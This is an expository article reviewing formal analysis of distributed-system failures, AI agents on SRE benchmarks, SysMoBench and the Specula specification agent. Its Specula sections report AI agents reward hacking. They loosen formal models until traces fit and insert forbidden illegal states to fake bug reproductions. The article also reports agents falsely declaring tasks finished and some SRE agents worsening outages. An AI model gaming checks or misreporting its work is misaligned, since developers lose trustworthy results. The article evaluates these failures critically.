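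The proof concerns states in which the outcome, 0 or 1, is still open. At least one starting state must be open. The possible starting states can be arranged in a line so that neighbours differ in only one machine's input. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, a state that leads to 0 would be next to one that leads to 1 somewhere along the line. But if the machine whose input differs crashes immediately, the remaining machines have the same inputs in both states, so they must decide the same value in both. This contradicts the assumption that the two states lead to different outcomes.

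Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then show that the outcome can stay open. For any open state and any waiting message, some order of events delivers the message and leads to another open state. Repeating this for ever delivers every message without producing a decision. This can happen even if no machine crashes, as long as one could.

Such unlucky runs may be extremely rare, and practical systems work despite the theorem. Raft, for example, makes machines wait a random time before standing for election, so repeated ties are unlikely. But a guarantee of progress needs explicit assumptions about delays and crashes. IronFleet's depended on messages arriving promptly from some point on.

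The lease collapse happened because a further assumption, about load, stopped holding. Consensus did not fail, so the theorem does not explain the collapse. The lease manager could finish in time only if the number of servers waiting for leases was small enough. This was true in normal operation, but the DynamoDB outage made it false, and the manager's own retries then kept it false. An engineer who simply assumed a manageable load would have excluded this failure from the analysis.

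### Formal analysis with queues and clocks

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines metastable failure in the same kind of logic as `Recovers`. Each component has a potential, a number that is zero exactly when the component is in a good state and that the component's own steps never increase. For a server, the potential can be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can handle in one step. For its clients, it can be the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. A metastable failure is a run in which the outside world behaves well throughout, but at least one potential never settles permanently at zero.

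They prove that this requires a cycle of components, each of which can raise the next one's potential or prevent it from falling. For example, late replies make clients retry, and retries fill the server's queue, which delays more replies. Designers can look for such cycles by checking pairs of components, without exploring the whole system. If there are no such cycles, this kind of failure is impossible, provided the potentials describe the system correctly.

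A cycle does not always cause a failure, because the order of work matters too. In an example from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, while clients repeat unanswered requests every four steps. After a long enough surge, the backlog grows without limit. The server can recover if it keeps retries in a separate queue and answers original requests first. The researchers also analyse an incident at a gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. AWS's alternating health checks look similar, although they stopped once engineers intervened.

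*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead. Its simplest example is a server that handles 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for a reply and retry up to three times. A surge to 20 requests per second lasts 200 seconds and fills the queue to about 100 requests. In a simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended.

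Without retries, the server would clear 0.5 more requests per second than it received, so a queue of 100 would take about 200 seconds to empty. With retries, each client request can turn into four, which can raise the load to as much as 38 requests per second. Reducing arrivals to 8 per second let the simulated system recover quickly, much as throttling did at AWS.

To predict this without long simulations, Alvaro and colleagues reduce the system's state to two numbers, the requests in the queue and those waiting for a retry, and calculate how likely each is to rise or fall. A plot of the most likely directions takes milliseconds to produce and shows where the system drifts towards a full queue instead of an empty one.

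Their work also shows why "eventually" is too weak a requirement. In their probabilistic model, random fluctuations are certain to empty a full queue at some point, so the system always recovers. But a two-server example took about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its normal long-run behaviour. A liveness property such as `Recovers` would be true with probability one, but useless to customers. A better requirement would include a deadline and a probability, such as a 99% chance that all servers have leases within 15 minutes of DynamoDB's return.

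Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, show that the maximum queue length can determine whether a server recovers from a surge. They simulated a server that handles 10 requests per second, with a normal load of 5 requests per second and a timeout of 5 seconds. After the same ten-minute surge, the server recovered if its queue held at most 35 requests and stayed stuck if the queue held up to 150. This follows from the earlier calculation, because a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is less than the timeout, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

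The team included AWS researchers and published this in May 2025, five months before the lease collapse. AWS does not mention any such analysis of the lease manager in its account. Engineers still have to choose which queues and retries to include, and Isaacs and colleagues say that the method's predictions have little practical value until tests on the real system confirm them.

### AI agents on failing systems

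These prediction methods use queueing mathematics and simulation, not language models. Researchers have tested language models mainly on systems that have already failed. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injected faults such as wrong settings, buggy code and disk errors into live test systems to create 90 problems, which agents had to diagnose and then repair. The agents diagnosed 38% to 73% of the failures and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the language model and whether there were unrelated disturbances.

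In one problem, a metastable failure, the system received 3,000 requests per second from clients that gave up after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time started the collapse. Across the metastable problems, the agents reliably found the application's part in the failure, but none identified both interacting causes. In one run, the coding agent Codex found the resource shortage but dismissed the application's part as a consequence of it. Amazon Q had similarly confused cause and effect in the DynamoDB logs.

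The agents did much worse on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, including metastable ones, than on problems from older benchmarks. Without unrelated disturbances, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the older problems but only 28% of the new ones. The 28% figure is imprecise, since it rose to 49% when disturbances were added, which should have made the task harder. The language models date from early 2026, so the results may understate what the strongest models could do by the end of that year.

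Agents that misdiagnosed a failure still repaired it in 22% to 62% of cases, either by applying a standard remedy or by trying again when the symptoms persisted. This is useful during an outage, since a restart can end a retry storm even if nobody understands what caused it. But the cause remains, and another surge can start the storm again.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to a night on call. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and ran each agent every two minutes without telling it when a fault began. Many faults came from code changes that had passed their tests. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating causes, and a program with fixed rules and no language model came second. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

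The test was deliberately harsh. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, much less time than the AWS engineers took to end the lease collapse. Each run had a budget of less than $8, and the test used two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the scores are weak evidence of what the most capable models could do. One of the agents fully handled none of the faults when there were 60 and 17% when there were five, though other conditions differed too.

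Some agents also did harm. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left users with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods reduced failed or slow requests by 6% to 23%.

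## SysMoBench: testing whether language models can describe real systems

Researchers can test an agent's repair of a failing system by checking whether the system recovers, but testing whether a language model has described a system accurately is harder. Comparing the model's description with an expert's would be unreliable because two correct descriptions can look quite different, and most systems have no expert description. SysMoBench, the source of the spinlock example, instead compares the model's description with the running system. Cheng and colleagues developed it in 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

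### The task

The language model receives a system's source code and has to write a formal model of it in TLA+. It also writes a configuration file that specifies which small instance the model checker TLC should explore. The eleven systems range from a distributed queue with 175 lines of code to the 5,360-line leader election code in ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use to coordinate their machines.

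The instructions are detailed. For Etcd Raft, the Raft code behind the Etcd database, they list the types of message to include, the four roles a machine can have, and rules such as one vote per term. They also list what to leave out, including snapshots, where one of the HashiCorp Raft bugs was. They even specify the fault model, as "basic network message delays and losses". An engineer who had made all these decisions would already have done much of the work of writing the specification. Demirbas points out in a March 2026 review of the benchmark that SysMoBench largely leaves people to make the hard choice of what to abstract.

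People also supply the properties, and the instructions forbid the language model to define its own. Cheng and colleagues wrote property templates for each system, and a separate call to a language model adapts them to the names in the formal model. For example, `pc[t] = "in_cs"` in the mutual exclusion template might become `status[t] = "locked"`. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a language model can find the right properties. In the DynamoDB outage, finding the right property would have meant thinking of the rule against deleting active plans before the system broke it.

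### Four measures

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 100% if the whole text parses; otherwise 50% × (actions that parse separately ÷ all actions) |
| Runtime | Actions that occur without errors ÷ all actions in the formal model |
| Conformance | Actions in the code that the formal model matches ÷ all actions logged in the code |
| Invariants | Supplied properties that hold ÷ all supplied properties |

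A formal model must parse completely to get a runtime score, and it must run without errors to get the other two scores. Cheng and colleagues call all the supplied properties "invariants", including liveness properties.

A text can parse and still be impossible to run. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, tested four Claude language models on SysMoBench tasks in both TLA+ and JavaScript. Two of them wrote this line to represent a lock without an owner:

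```
NULL == CHOOSE v : v \notin Threads
```

It defines `NULL` as some value that is not a thread. The parser accepts this, but TLC cannot search through everything that is not a thread, so it stops with an error. Dubray found that one extra line in the instructions prevents the mistake.

Conformance is the hardest measure to automate. Cheng and colleagues added logging to each system and used TLC to replay the traces in the formal model. The formal model may use different names from the code, so a language model has to match them. It could make mistakes, but they inspected the matches and found them correct. They also took formal models of the spinlock and Etcd Raft that they knew to be correct and made ten variants with different names and levels of detail, all of which got perfect scores on every measure.

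### Results from 2025

Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each had five attempts per system, with up to three rounds of corrections, and the best result counted. In the direct method, the language model wrote the formal model from the code and the instructions. In the translation method, it translated the code statement by statement, then assembled the pieces. In a third method, it worked only from traces and never produced a formal model that ran.

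Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall. These are some of its results:

| System | Method | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | Direct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft | Direct | 100% | 25% | 7.69% | 69.23% |
| Etcd Raft | Translation | 100% | 66.67% | 15.38% | 92.31% |
| Distributed queue | Translation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| ZooKeeper election | Both | 100% | 0% | – | – |

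The other three language models also did well on the spinlock, with 80% conformance by the direct method and 100% by translation. But with the direct method, none of them wrote a formal model of Etcd Raft that parsed.

The paper's appendix gives only percentages, but the likely counts can be inferred from them. The conformance scores for Etcd Raft match 1 and 2 actions out of 13, and the invariant scores match 9 and 12 properties out of 13, though totals that are multiples of 13 would fit too. GPT-5's syntax score on Etcd Raft was 47.87%, which is half of 45/47, so errors in two of 47 actions could explain it. On the spinlock, some invariant scores were 85.71%, or 6/7, and Dubray confirms that the benchmark has seven properties for the TLA+ version of that task.

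A formal model that matches one action in 13 is a poor description of Etcd Raft, yet it satisfied about two thirds of the properties. One likely reason is that it did very little, and a formal model in which little happens violates few safety properties. It ran without errors, so its runtime score of 25% means that three quarters of its actions never occurred during the exploration. The distributed queue is a more extreme case. The formal models that all four language models produced by translation satisfied every property but matched no actions in the code. Because all four scored zero, the conformance check may be partly at fault. A compiler had generated the queue's code, and such code needed a different method of matching traces.

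Overall, the formal models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that language models reason poorly about time. For the spinlock, they classified 70 liveness violations and attributed 68 to fairness assumptions that were missing, too broad or too narrow. For example, a language model might apply weak fairness to the whole `Next` formula. This only requires that some step keeps happening, so one thread could keep taking steps while another waited forever. Fairness is also harder to infer from the code than the rest of the formal model, because it depends partly on how the machine schedules threads.

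Even imperfect formal models were useful. Cheng and colleagues had language models write formal models of older versions of five systems, without hints about bugs, and model checking reproduced a known bug in each. In the Asterinas mutex, another kind of lock, a thread that failed to take the lock would unlock it while a different thread was still using it.

### Textbook modelling

In May 2026, the team published new results in an article for SIGOPS, an association of operating systems researchers. Most of the eleven language models tested scored close to 100% on syntax. Runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. Conformance scores averaged about 46% and invariant scores about 41%, but the best models did much better than the average on invariants, where scores ranged from 16% to 81% and Gemini 3.1 scored highest.

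The results still depended heavily on the system. Nearly every language model did well on the spinlock and two other Asterinas locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on Redis Raft, another implementation of Raft. Cheng and colleagues now weight syntax and runtime at 15% each in the overall score, and conformance and invariants at 35% each. If those weights apply here, a formal model that parsed and ran perfectly but failed everything else would have scored 30%, which is higher than Claude's 25%.

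In an early experiment described in the SIGOPS article, the team asked Claude to specify Etcd's Raft code. The result parsed, ran and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd. The team calls it textbook modelling when a language model reproduces a published protocol instead of describing the code. Such a formal model can easily satisfy the invariants, because the published protocol is usually correct. But it is useless for finding a bug like the race in HashiCorp Raft, which arose because the code departed from the protocol.

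Claude Sonnet's formal model of the ZooKeeper election contains two clear examples. In the election, servers send each other votes, and they often change their votes from one round to the next. Each server stores the votes it receives in a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote replaces the old one from the same server. The formal model put them in a set instead (`\cup` means "union"):

```
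recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
```

Suppose server B votes for itself and then for C. The code keeps only the vote for C, while the formal model keeps both. If a later step counts votes to see whether there is a majority, it may count B twice. The formal model should have stored one vote per sender, in the same way that `pc` stores one value per thread in the spinlock:

```
recvVotes' = [recvVotes EXCEPT ![sender] = newVote]
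```

The other mistake concerns the round number, which each server keeps in a counter. When a message arrives from a later round, the code first raises the server's counter to match and then processes the message. The formal model merged these steps into a single guard, a condition that must hold before the action can happen:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

If the server is in round 1 and the message comes from round 2, the condition is false and the formal model cannot process the message. According to SIGOPS, the real servers process such messages in every election round.

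The guard removes real states, so it can hide bugs. The set of votes adds impossible states, which tend to cause false alarms. It also removes real states, because the formal model cannot delete B's old vote.

SIGOPS's explanation is that language models know the protocols but not how a particular program divides an action into steps. Dubray found something similar on a smaller scale. The Asterinas spinlock has a blocking call and a non-blocking call, with which a thread tries for the lock once and gives up if it is taken. Three of the four language models, writing in JavaScript, described the blocking call correctly but got the non-blocking call wrong in the simple case where the lock is free.

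### Transition validation

The conformance scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because the team changed the check. In 2025, TLC tried to follow each trace through the formal model. The new method, transition validation, cuts the traces into windows, each containing one action and the states before and after it. TLC starts the formal model in the earlier state and checks whether the action can lead to the later one. Each window counts separately, so a mistake early in a trace does not affect the rest, and every action gets its own pass rate.

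For the spinlock, three windows might look like this:

| Before | Action | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Thread 0 takes the lock | Held by thread 0 |
| Held by thread 0 | Thread 1 tries to take it | Held by thread 0 |
| Held by thread 0 | Thread 0 releases it | Free |

Dubray recorded 28 windows from the real spinlock. Nothing changes in six of them, as in the second row, so a description in which nothing ever happens scores 6/28, or 21.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got this score in JavaScript with a description that never left its initial state. The description also satisfied all three safety properties in that version of the task.

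A formal model that allows too much can pass as well, because the test only requires that the action can produce the recorded state. Dubray tried this with a TLA+ model in which taking the lock could make any thread its owner. The model passed all 28 windows, but only 11 when Dubray required the recorded state to be the only possible result. Checking mutual exclusion would not necessarily expose the error, since the lock still has only one recorded owner at a time. The stricter test works for the spinlock traces because each action has a single correct result, but in many concurrent systems an action can have several correct results.

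Starting a check in the middle of a run can also make a correct action fail. Claude Fable 5's JavaScript description failed all 11 windows in which a thread releases the lock. The description used an extra variable to record each thread's status and allowed a release only if that variable had the right value. In a run from the beginning, the variable had that value and the release worked. But the windows recorded only whether the lock was held and by whom, so the variable had the wrong value when the check began. Dubray counts this as a defect in the description, but it is at least as much a limitation of the check.

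SysMoBench's own version is more flexible, because a coding agent adapts the check to each formal model. When Dubray ran that version, Fable 5's TLA+ formal model passed all 22 windows. However, the agent can also adapt the check too far. Haiku 4.5 had written a TLA+ action called `AcquireLock` in which a thread only requests the lock. The agent interpreted the name the same way, chose windows to match, and gave the formal model 19 out of 19. A check with a fixed meaning for `AcquireLock` would have required the thread to own the lock afterwards.

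Any such check covers only code that ran while the system was recording traces. In one run on an Asterinas reader-writer lock, the action `AcquireUpReadLock` had no windows because nothing had called the corresponding code. Dubray's 28 windows cover only 8 of the 18 possible combinations of state and action. None shows a thread spinning, because the logging records a blocking call only once it succeeds. A perfect conformance score for the spinlock is therefore not evidence that the specification describes spinning correctly.

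The windows can also leave out part of the state. SIGOPS gives the example of representing a Raft log by its length and the term of its last entry. This is not enough to check an action that reads an entry in the middle of the log, so the team relaxes such checks by hand.

### Does conformance penalise good abstraction?

Demirbas likes the benchmark but worries that its conformance measure favours line-by-line translations of the code. Much of the value of a formal model comes from leaving out details that do not matter, but doing so may make the model match the traces less well. Demirbas asks how a benchmark could reward a language model for removing irrelevant detail.

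One of Dubray's experiments shows that this can happen. TLA+ authors often describe taking a lock as an action that is possible only when the lock is free, so a failed attempt is not an action. Dubray's strict check needed a result for every recorded action, including the six failed attempts. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote TLA+ in the usual style and averaged 78.6%, or 22 out of 28, although they were right about every window the check could score.

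Cheng and colleagues partly answer the objection. They ask for the level of detail that earlier bug-finding work needed, and they compare behaviour, not structure. A formal model may be more detailed than the traces, because their software can infer events missing from the traces. But they acknowledge that a model less detailed than the traces could fail.

This is reasonable if the purpose is to find bugs in code. ChatGPT's first TLA+ version of the DNS race simplified the original in a way that hid the race. But a formal model that merges harmless steps may be better for understanding a design, and SysMoBench could give such a model a lower score.

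The invariant measure has a related problem. If the code contains a bug, an accurate formal model will violate whichever property the bug breaks, and will lose points as a result.

Demirbas also objects that the benchmark contains too many similar systems. Five of its seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election, which have well-known published protocols. Software like DynamoDB's DNS automation has no textbook version to copy, so the results may not carry over to it. Cheng and colleagues say that adding a system takes about four days, mostly to set up the logging.

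### Etcd Raft in July 2026

Dubray's study includes newer results for Etcd Raft. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each wrote five descriptions of it. This time they only had to write a JavaScript function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The state consisted of each machine's role, term, vote, log length and number of committed entries. Dubray recorded 97 windows from three machines in scripted scenarios without crashes, and wrote a reference description that matched all of them.

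In the same format, all 40 descriptions of two simpler systems, the spinlock and a distributed lock service, passed every check, but none of the 20 descriptions of Etcd Raft did. The choice of JavaScript probably matters little, because the four language models had done just as well in TLA+ on the spinlock when Dubray gave them equally simple formats and the same rules.

The zero makes the results sound worse than they were. Four of Fable 5's five descriptions matched all 97 windows, and Opus 4.8's matched between 83 and 93. Most of the mismatches involved voting. In one window, a machine in term 2 that has voted for itself receives a request from an up-to-date candidate in term 3. The machine should move to term 3 and vote for the candidate, but some descriptions moved it to term 3 and refused the vote. Raft's published rule compares the terms of the last log entries before comparing the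 lengths of the logs. The simplified state did not include the terms of individual entries, so the language models had to adapt the rule, which most failed to do.

Fable 5's four descriptions failed for a different reason. A Raft leader sends heartbeats to show that it is still alive, and these also tell the other machines how many entries it has committed. In one description, a machine receiving a heartbeat accepted this number without checking that its own log was long enough. Fable 5 correctly explained in a comment that a leader never sends a number that is too high. But the model checker tried every number in the allowed range and found a state in which a machine had committed entries that it did not have. Whether this is an error depends on the fault model. Etcd's code guards against a number that is too high, but the instructions did not specify whether the description had to.

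Dubray then showed each language model its failed windows and violated properties and let it rewrite the description once. After this, six of the 20 descriptions passed everything, four by Fable 5 and two by Opus 4.8. In three of its five rewrites, Sonnet 4.6 fixed the failures it had seen but broke much of what had worked before. One of these descriptions fell from 95 matching windows to 59. Retesting only the failed windows would not have revealed this. Agents with tools and many more rounds of feedback can do much better. SIGOPS reports that the team's own system, Specula, gets full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench.

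## Specula: AI agents that derive specifications from code

Specula is a set of instructions and tools for coding agents such as Claude Code. The agents start from a system's source code and the documents that come with it. They propose invariants, write a formal model in TLA+, compare it with the running code and search it for bugs. They have to decide which properties to check and what to leave out of the model, whereas SysMoBench specifies both for the language model. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as it stood in July 2026 and reports 249 bugs in 48 open-source projects.

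Several of the researchers had previously specified ZooKeeper and the Asterinas locks by hand, which took months, partly because real code departs from published protocols. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example from ZooKeeper, which carries out one atomic action of its protocol as several concurrent operations to save time. A model of the protocol alone cannot show bugs that arise between those operations. According to *Presentation of the TLAi+ Challenge Winning Project*, Specula began as a hackathon project for a 2025 competition on AI and TLA+, which it won.

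### Invariants with evidence

The agents first read the code, comments, tests, documentation, bug reports and revision history. From these they infer what the system must guarantee and under which failures. They must cite evidence for each invariant, such as a particular commit. Some invariants come from the protocol the system implements, and others are specific to the program.

In Raft, a committed entry must survive crashes. For Etcd's Raft code, the agents wrote:

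```
CommittedInDurableStorage ==
  \A s \in Server : commitIndex[s] <= durable_storage[s]
```

Here `commitIndex[s]` is the position of the last log entry that server `s` treats as committed, and `durable_storage[s]` is the position of the last entry on its disk.

MongoDB's replication also follows Raft, so a language model that relied on the textbook would write the same formula. But the agents found a change in MongoDB's revision history that made this invariant too strong. In one configuration, MongoDB reports an entry as committed once a majority of the machines hold it in memory, without waiting for their disks. The agents therefore wrote a weaker invariant:

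```
CommittedInLog ==
  \A s \in Server : commitIndex[s] <= Len(log[s])
```

Suppose a server has eight entries in its log, has written seven of them to disk and regards all eight as committed. The formula for Etcd doesn't allow more entries to be committed than are on disk, so a model checker using it would report a deliberate design decision as a bug. The formula for MongoDB only requires that no more entries are committed than are in the log, so the server satisfies it. Users who configure a server to commit entries before writing them to disk accept that committed data can disappear if enough machines crash together, as it did when Kingsbury crashed a Galera cluster.

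The two formulas also show how easily a specification can differ from its description. In the paper, the comment above each one says that committed entries are on a majority's disks or in a majority's logs, but neither formula mentions a majority. If server A has an entry on disk and regards it as committed, while B and C have never received it, the first formula holds even though its comment is false. Another invariant may cover this case, but an engineer who read only the comments would think these formulas guaranteed more than they do.

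### Choosing what to leave out

The invariants determine how much detail the formal model needs. Papaya, for example, is a hash map (a data structure that looks up values by key) that many threads can use at once. One of its invariants is that no entry gets lost, so the agents modelled the pointer to each entry and the byte that records the state of its slot. They left out the function that computes where a key belongs because no invariant depended on it.

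The result is a reference model covering everything relevant to the invariants. It usually has too many states to explore, so the agents split it into scenarios, which are smaller formal models that each cover one risky situation. One scenario for Etcd concerns a leader that answers reads without contacting the other machines, and might return old data if they have since elected a new leader. For this scenario, the agents switched off crashes, allowed two reads and replaced the voting procedure with a single step that picks an eligible leader.

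The agents choose scenarios by looking for evidence of trouble. In ScyllaDB, a distributed database, developers had repeatedly fixed the code for changing which machines may vote, and the fixes were inconsistent. The agents therefore wrote a scenario in which a machine has a vote in the old configuration but not in the new one. Model checking then found a new bug that could leave a read waiting forever.

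Cheng and colleagues argue that any violation in a scenario is also a violation in the reference model, because a scenario only restricts or combines steps that the reference model already allows. But a scenario can miss violations that are possible in the reference model. A bug that requires a crash during one of those reads cannot appear in the Etcd scenario, and combining steps can hide a race, as it did in ChatGPT's translation of the DNS automation. The value of a clean result therefore depends on the choice of scenarios.

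### The repair that fitted every trace

To check whether a formal model matches the code, the agents add logging to the system, run it and replay the traces in TLC. The formal models of all 48 systems needed repairs. These repairs create an opportunity for reward hacking, in which an AI system meets a measurable goal in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent can make the traces fit by making the formal model more permissive. For example, a formal model in which a machine may vote for any candidate will match every recorded election, even if the machines followed stricter rules.

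Cheng and colleagues found a subtler case in Kudu, a storage system that uses Raft. The formal model of how a follower accepts log entries did not match a trace. To fix it, the agent made the follower discard everything after a certain point in its log and write the leader's entries there. The traces now fitted. In the correct version, the follower discards entries only when they conflict with the leader's. The difference appears if a message arrives late:

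| Event | Log after the agent's repair | Log after the correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Follower receives entries a, b and c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Follower learns that all three are committed | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| An older message arrives containing only b, for position 2 | a, b | a, b, c |

The agent's version loses a committed entry. Replaying traces reveals this only if one of them happens to contain such a delay. Model checking finds it because TLC tries late deliveries and checks the resulting states against State Machine Safety, an invariant from the Raft paper. The invariant requires any two servers to have the same entry at every position that both have marked as committed. The faulty repair violates it, because one server has lost its entry at position 3 while the others still have c.

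Specula therefore uses both checks. Trace replay detects a formal model that cannot do what the code did, and model checking detects one that can reach forbidden states. But model checking catches an overly permissive formal model only if the extra behaviour breaks a listed invariant. Dubray's overly permissive lock, for example, might pass both checks.

The opposite mistake worries me more. When TLC reports a violation caused by a real bug in the code, the agent may wrongly blame the formal model and tighten it until the violation disappears. Cheng and colleagues say that trace replay will then reject the tightened model, but that works only if a recorded run contains the behaviour the agent removed. The bugs that most need model checking hardly ever occur in ordinary runs. The evaluation does not measure how many real bugs the agent hid in this way.

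### From a violation to a failing test

A violation that survives these checks has still only been shown in the formal model, so the agents try to reproduce it in the real system. They have to force the code to follow the order of events in TLC's trace. They first use only the system's public interface, with delays between calls. If that fails, they set up a realistic starting state, such as what a crash would leave behind, and finally they add delays inside the code. They may not change the code's logic, call its private functions or put the system directly into an illegal state.

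The developers of libgomp, which runs parallel threads for programs compiled with GCC, asked the Specula team for help with an unfinished patch. The patch introduced a faster barrier, a point where threads wait until all of them have arrived. Specula ran for about six hours, and people then spent 1.5 hours reviewing the results. They found two bugs, which the patch's developer confirmed.

One bug was in the patch. The code stored the barrier's round number and several flags in a single integer. At the start of each round, it recalculated the integer from the round number alone, which erased the flags, and then restored only one of them. If a thread had just requested cancellation, the cancellation flag could disappear before every thread had read it, so some threads would stop while the others continued.

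The other bug had been in libgomp since 2021. Threads asleep at a barrier sometimes have to wake up to do more work. On one of two paths that wake a thread, the code failed to mark the work as pending, so the thread could go back to sleep and the program would hang. The hang occurred only if an outside thread finished its task after all the others had fallen asleep. The agents made it happen every time by delaying the outside thread.

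Adding a delay like this is a fair way to test, since an operating system can pause a thread at any moment, but it does not show how often the bug would occur naturally. In March 2026, Cheng sent a test of this type to the developers of LLVM's equivalent library (*Add reproducer for steal-after-finish race in proxy task OOO path*, Cheng 2026). It reproduces a race in which the main thread can shut down a team of threads while one task is still in a queue. With added delays and no changes to the logic, the test triggered the race in all five runs.

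Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% turned out to be real bugs. For 48.8%, the agents found evidence that the formal model or the invariant was wrong. They judged another 1% to be real but could not reproduce them. Without this stage, about half of the reports would have been false alarms.

Agents can also reward-hack the reproduction stage. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. In 33 cases the agents failed to reproduce the bug and correctly gave up. In the other six they forced a failure by inserting an illegal state into the running system, which the instructions forbid. Claude Opus 4.8 never did this with the same instructions.

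### 249 bugs

The 48 projects are 36 distributed systems and 12 concurrent ones, written in seven programming languages. Of the 249 bugs, 207 were new, and developers already knew about the other 42 but had not fixed them. The team reported 89 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time of the paper.

Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because the agents reproduced every bug. A failing test is strong evidence that a behaviour can happen, but developers may not agree that the behaviour is wrong. Nobody outside the team had confirmed the remaining 139 new bugs, including all 15 in MongoDB. Four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmations: the research prototype Autobahn, RabbitMQ's Raft library, and two libraries that hardware devices use to authenticate each other.

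Model checking found 200 of the bugs, and the agents found the other 49 while reading the code and writing the formal model. Half of the traces that led to violations had nine steps or fewer, and 90% had at most 18. The DNS race took 11 steps in Demirbas's formal model, which is within this range, but Amazon's 35-step DynamoDB bug was much longer.

Checking a system took a median of 3.69 hours and $57 in language model fees, and the most expensive check cost $168. Even with several hours of human review, this is far cheaper than months of expert work.

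Cheng and colleagues tested Specula on five systems against plain Claude Code and Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools. They also ran Specula with two weaker language models. They scored the formal models on SysMoBench's four measures.

| Agent | Language model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
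| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% | 0 |

Specula's results depend on both its procedure and the language model it uses. Sonnet 4.6 with Specula wrote better formal models and found more bugs than Opus 4.8 without it. Compared with Opus 4.8 using Specula, Sonnet 4.6 scored just 10 points lower on two measures but found only a sixth as many bugs. It read the projects less deeply and so left more of the code's behaviour out of its models. It also cost more per bug, at about $59 compared with $16 for Opus 4.8. Haiku 4.5 often declared the task finished before it was.

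The 62 to 2 comparison probably exaggerates Specula's advantage. Specula spent between 5 and 37 times as much as plain Claude Code on each system, and the paper does not test the simpler agents with the same budget. The five systems in the comparison also account for 82 of the 249 bugs in the full list, or about 16 each, while the other 43 systems average about four.

Newer language models may need less help. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Nobody has compared this approach with Specula on the same code.

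### What the perfect score measures

Specula's 100% score for invariants measures its formal models, not whether its agents found the right invariants. SysMoBench requires invariants that people have verified, so Cheng and colleagues wrote a set by hand for the five systems and tested the formal models against it.

The score is also surprisingly high. Specula found 62 bugs in these systems, so accurate formal models should have violated the properties that those bugs break and lost points. Yet the models satisfied every hand-written invariant. Either those invariants did not cover the 62 bugs, or the check did not explore enough states to reach them. If the invariants did not cover the bugs, then the agents' own list was better at finding bugs than the one the researchers wrote for scoring, which is to Specula's credit. But it would also show that a model can satisfy every invariant on a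 list even when the system has many bugs.

The evaluation did not measure how complete the agents' list of invariants was. The 42 known bugs cannot serve as a test of this, because the agents read bug reports while looking for invariants and because there is no count of the known bugs they missed. A fairer test would hide a project's recent bug reports and fixes from the agents, then count how many of those bugs their invariants caught.

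Specula found three bugs in the HashiCorp Raft library, where Lim also describes three. One of Specula's is a gray failure that is not among Lim's: a leader whose disk has stalled keeps sending heartbeats, so the group can neither commit entries nor elect a new leader. At most two of the bugs can therefore be the same, so if both teams tested the same code, each missed at least one bug that the other found.

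### Where the invariants came from

The agents cited the code or its comments as evidence for 87% of the invariants, and bug reports, proposed changes or security notices for 74%. They cited documentation or published literature for only 20%. These percentages overlap because an invariant can have several sources. Checking code against a specification derived from that same code seems circular.

Specula can still find bugs if different parts of the code are inconsistent. SONiC, an operating system for network switches, has a module that sets up groups of devices that can take over from one another. The module notified every component that relied on a group when setting it up, but not when dismantling it, so those components continued to rely on a group that no longer existed. The agents inferred from the setup code that the module should also notify them when dismantling a group.

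A similar inference might have exposed the DynamoDB race, since an agent could have worked out from the rollback code that the active plan must always exist. An agent could likewise infer from IronFleet's duplicate check that each request should run only once, although IronFleet's specification never required this.

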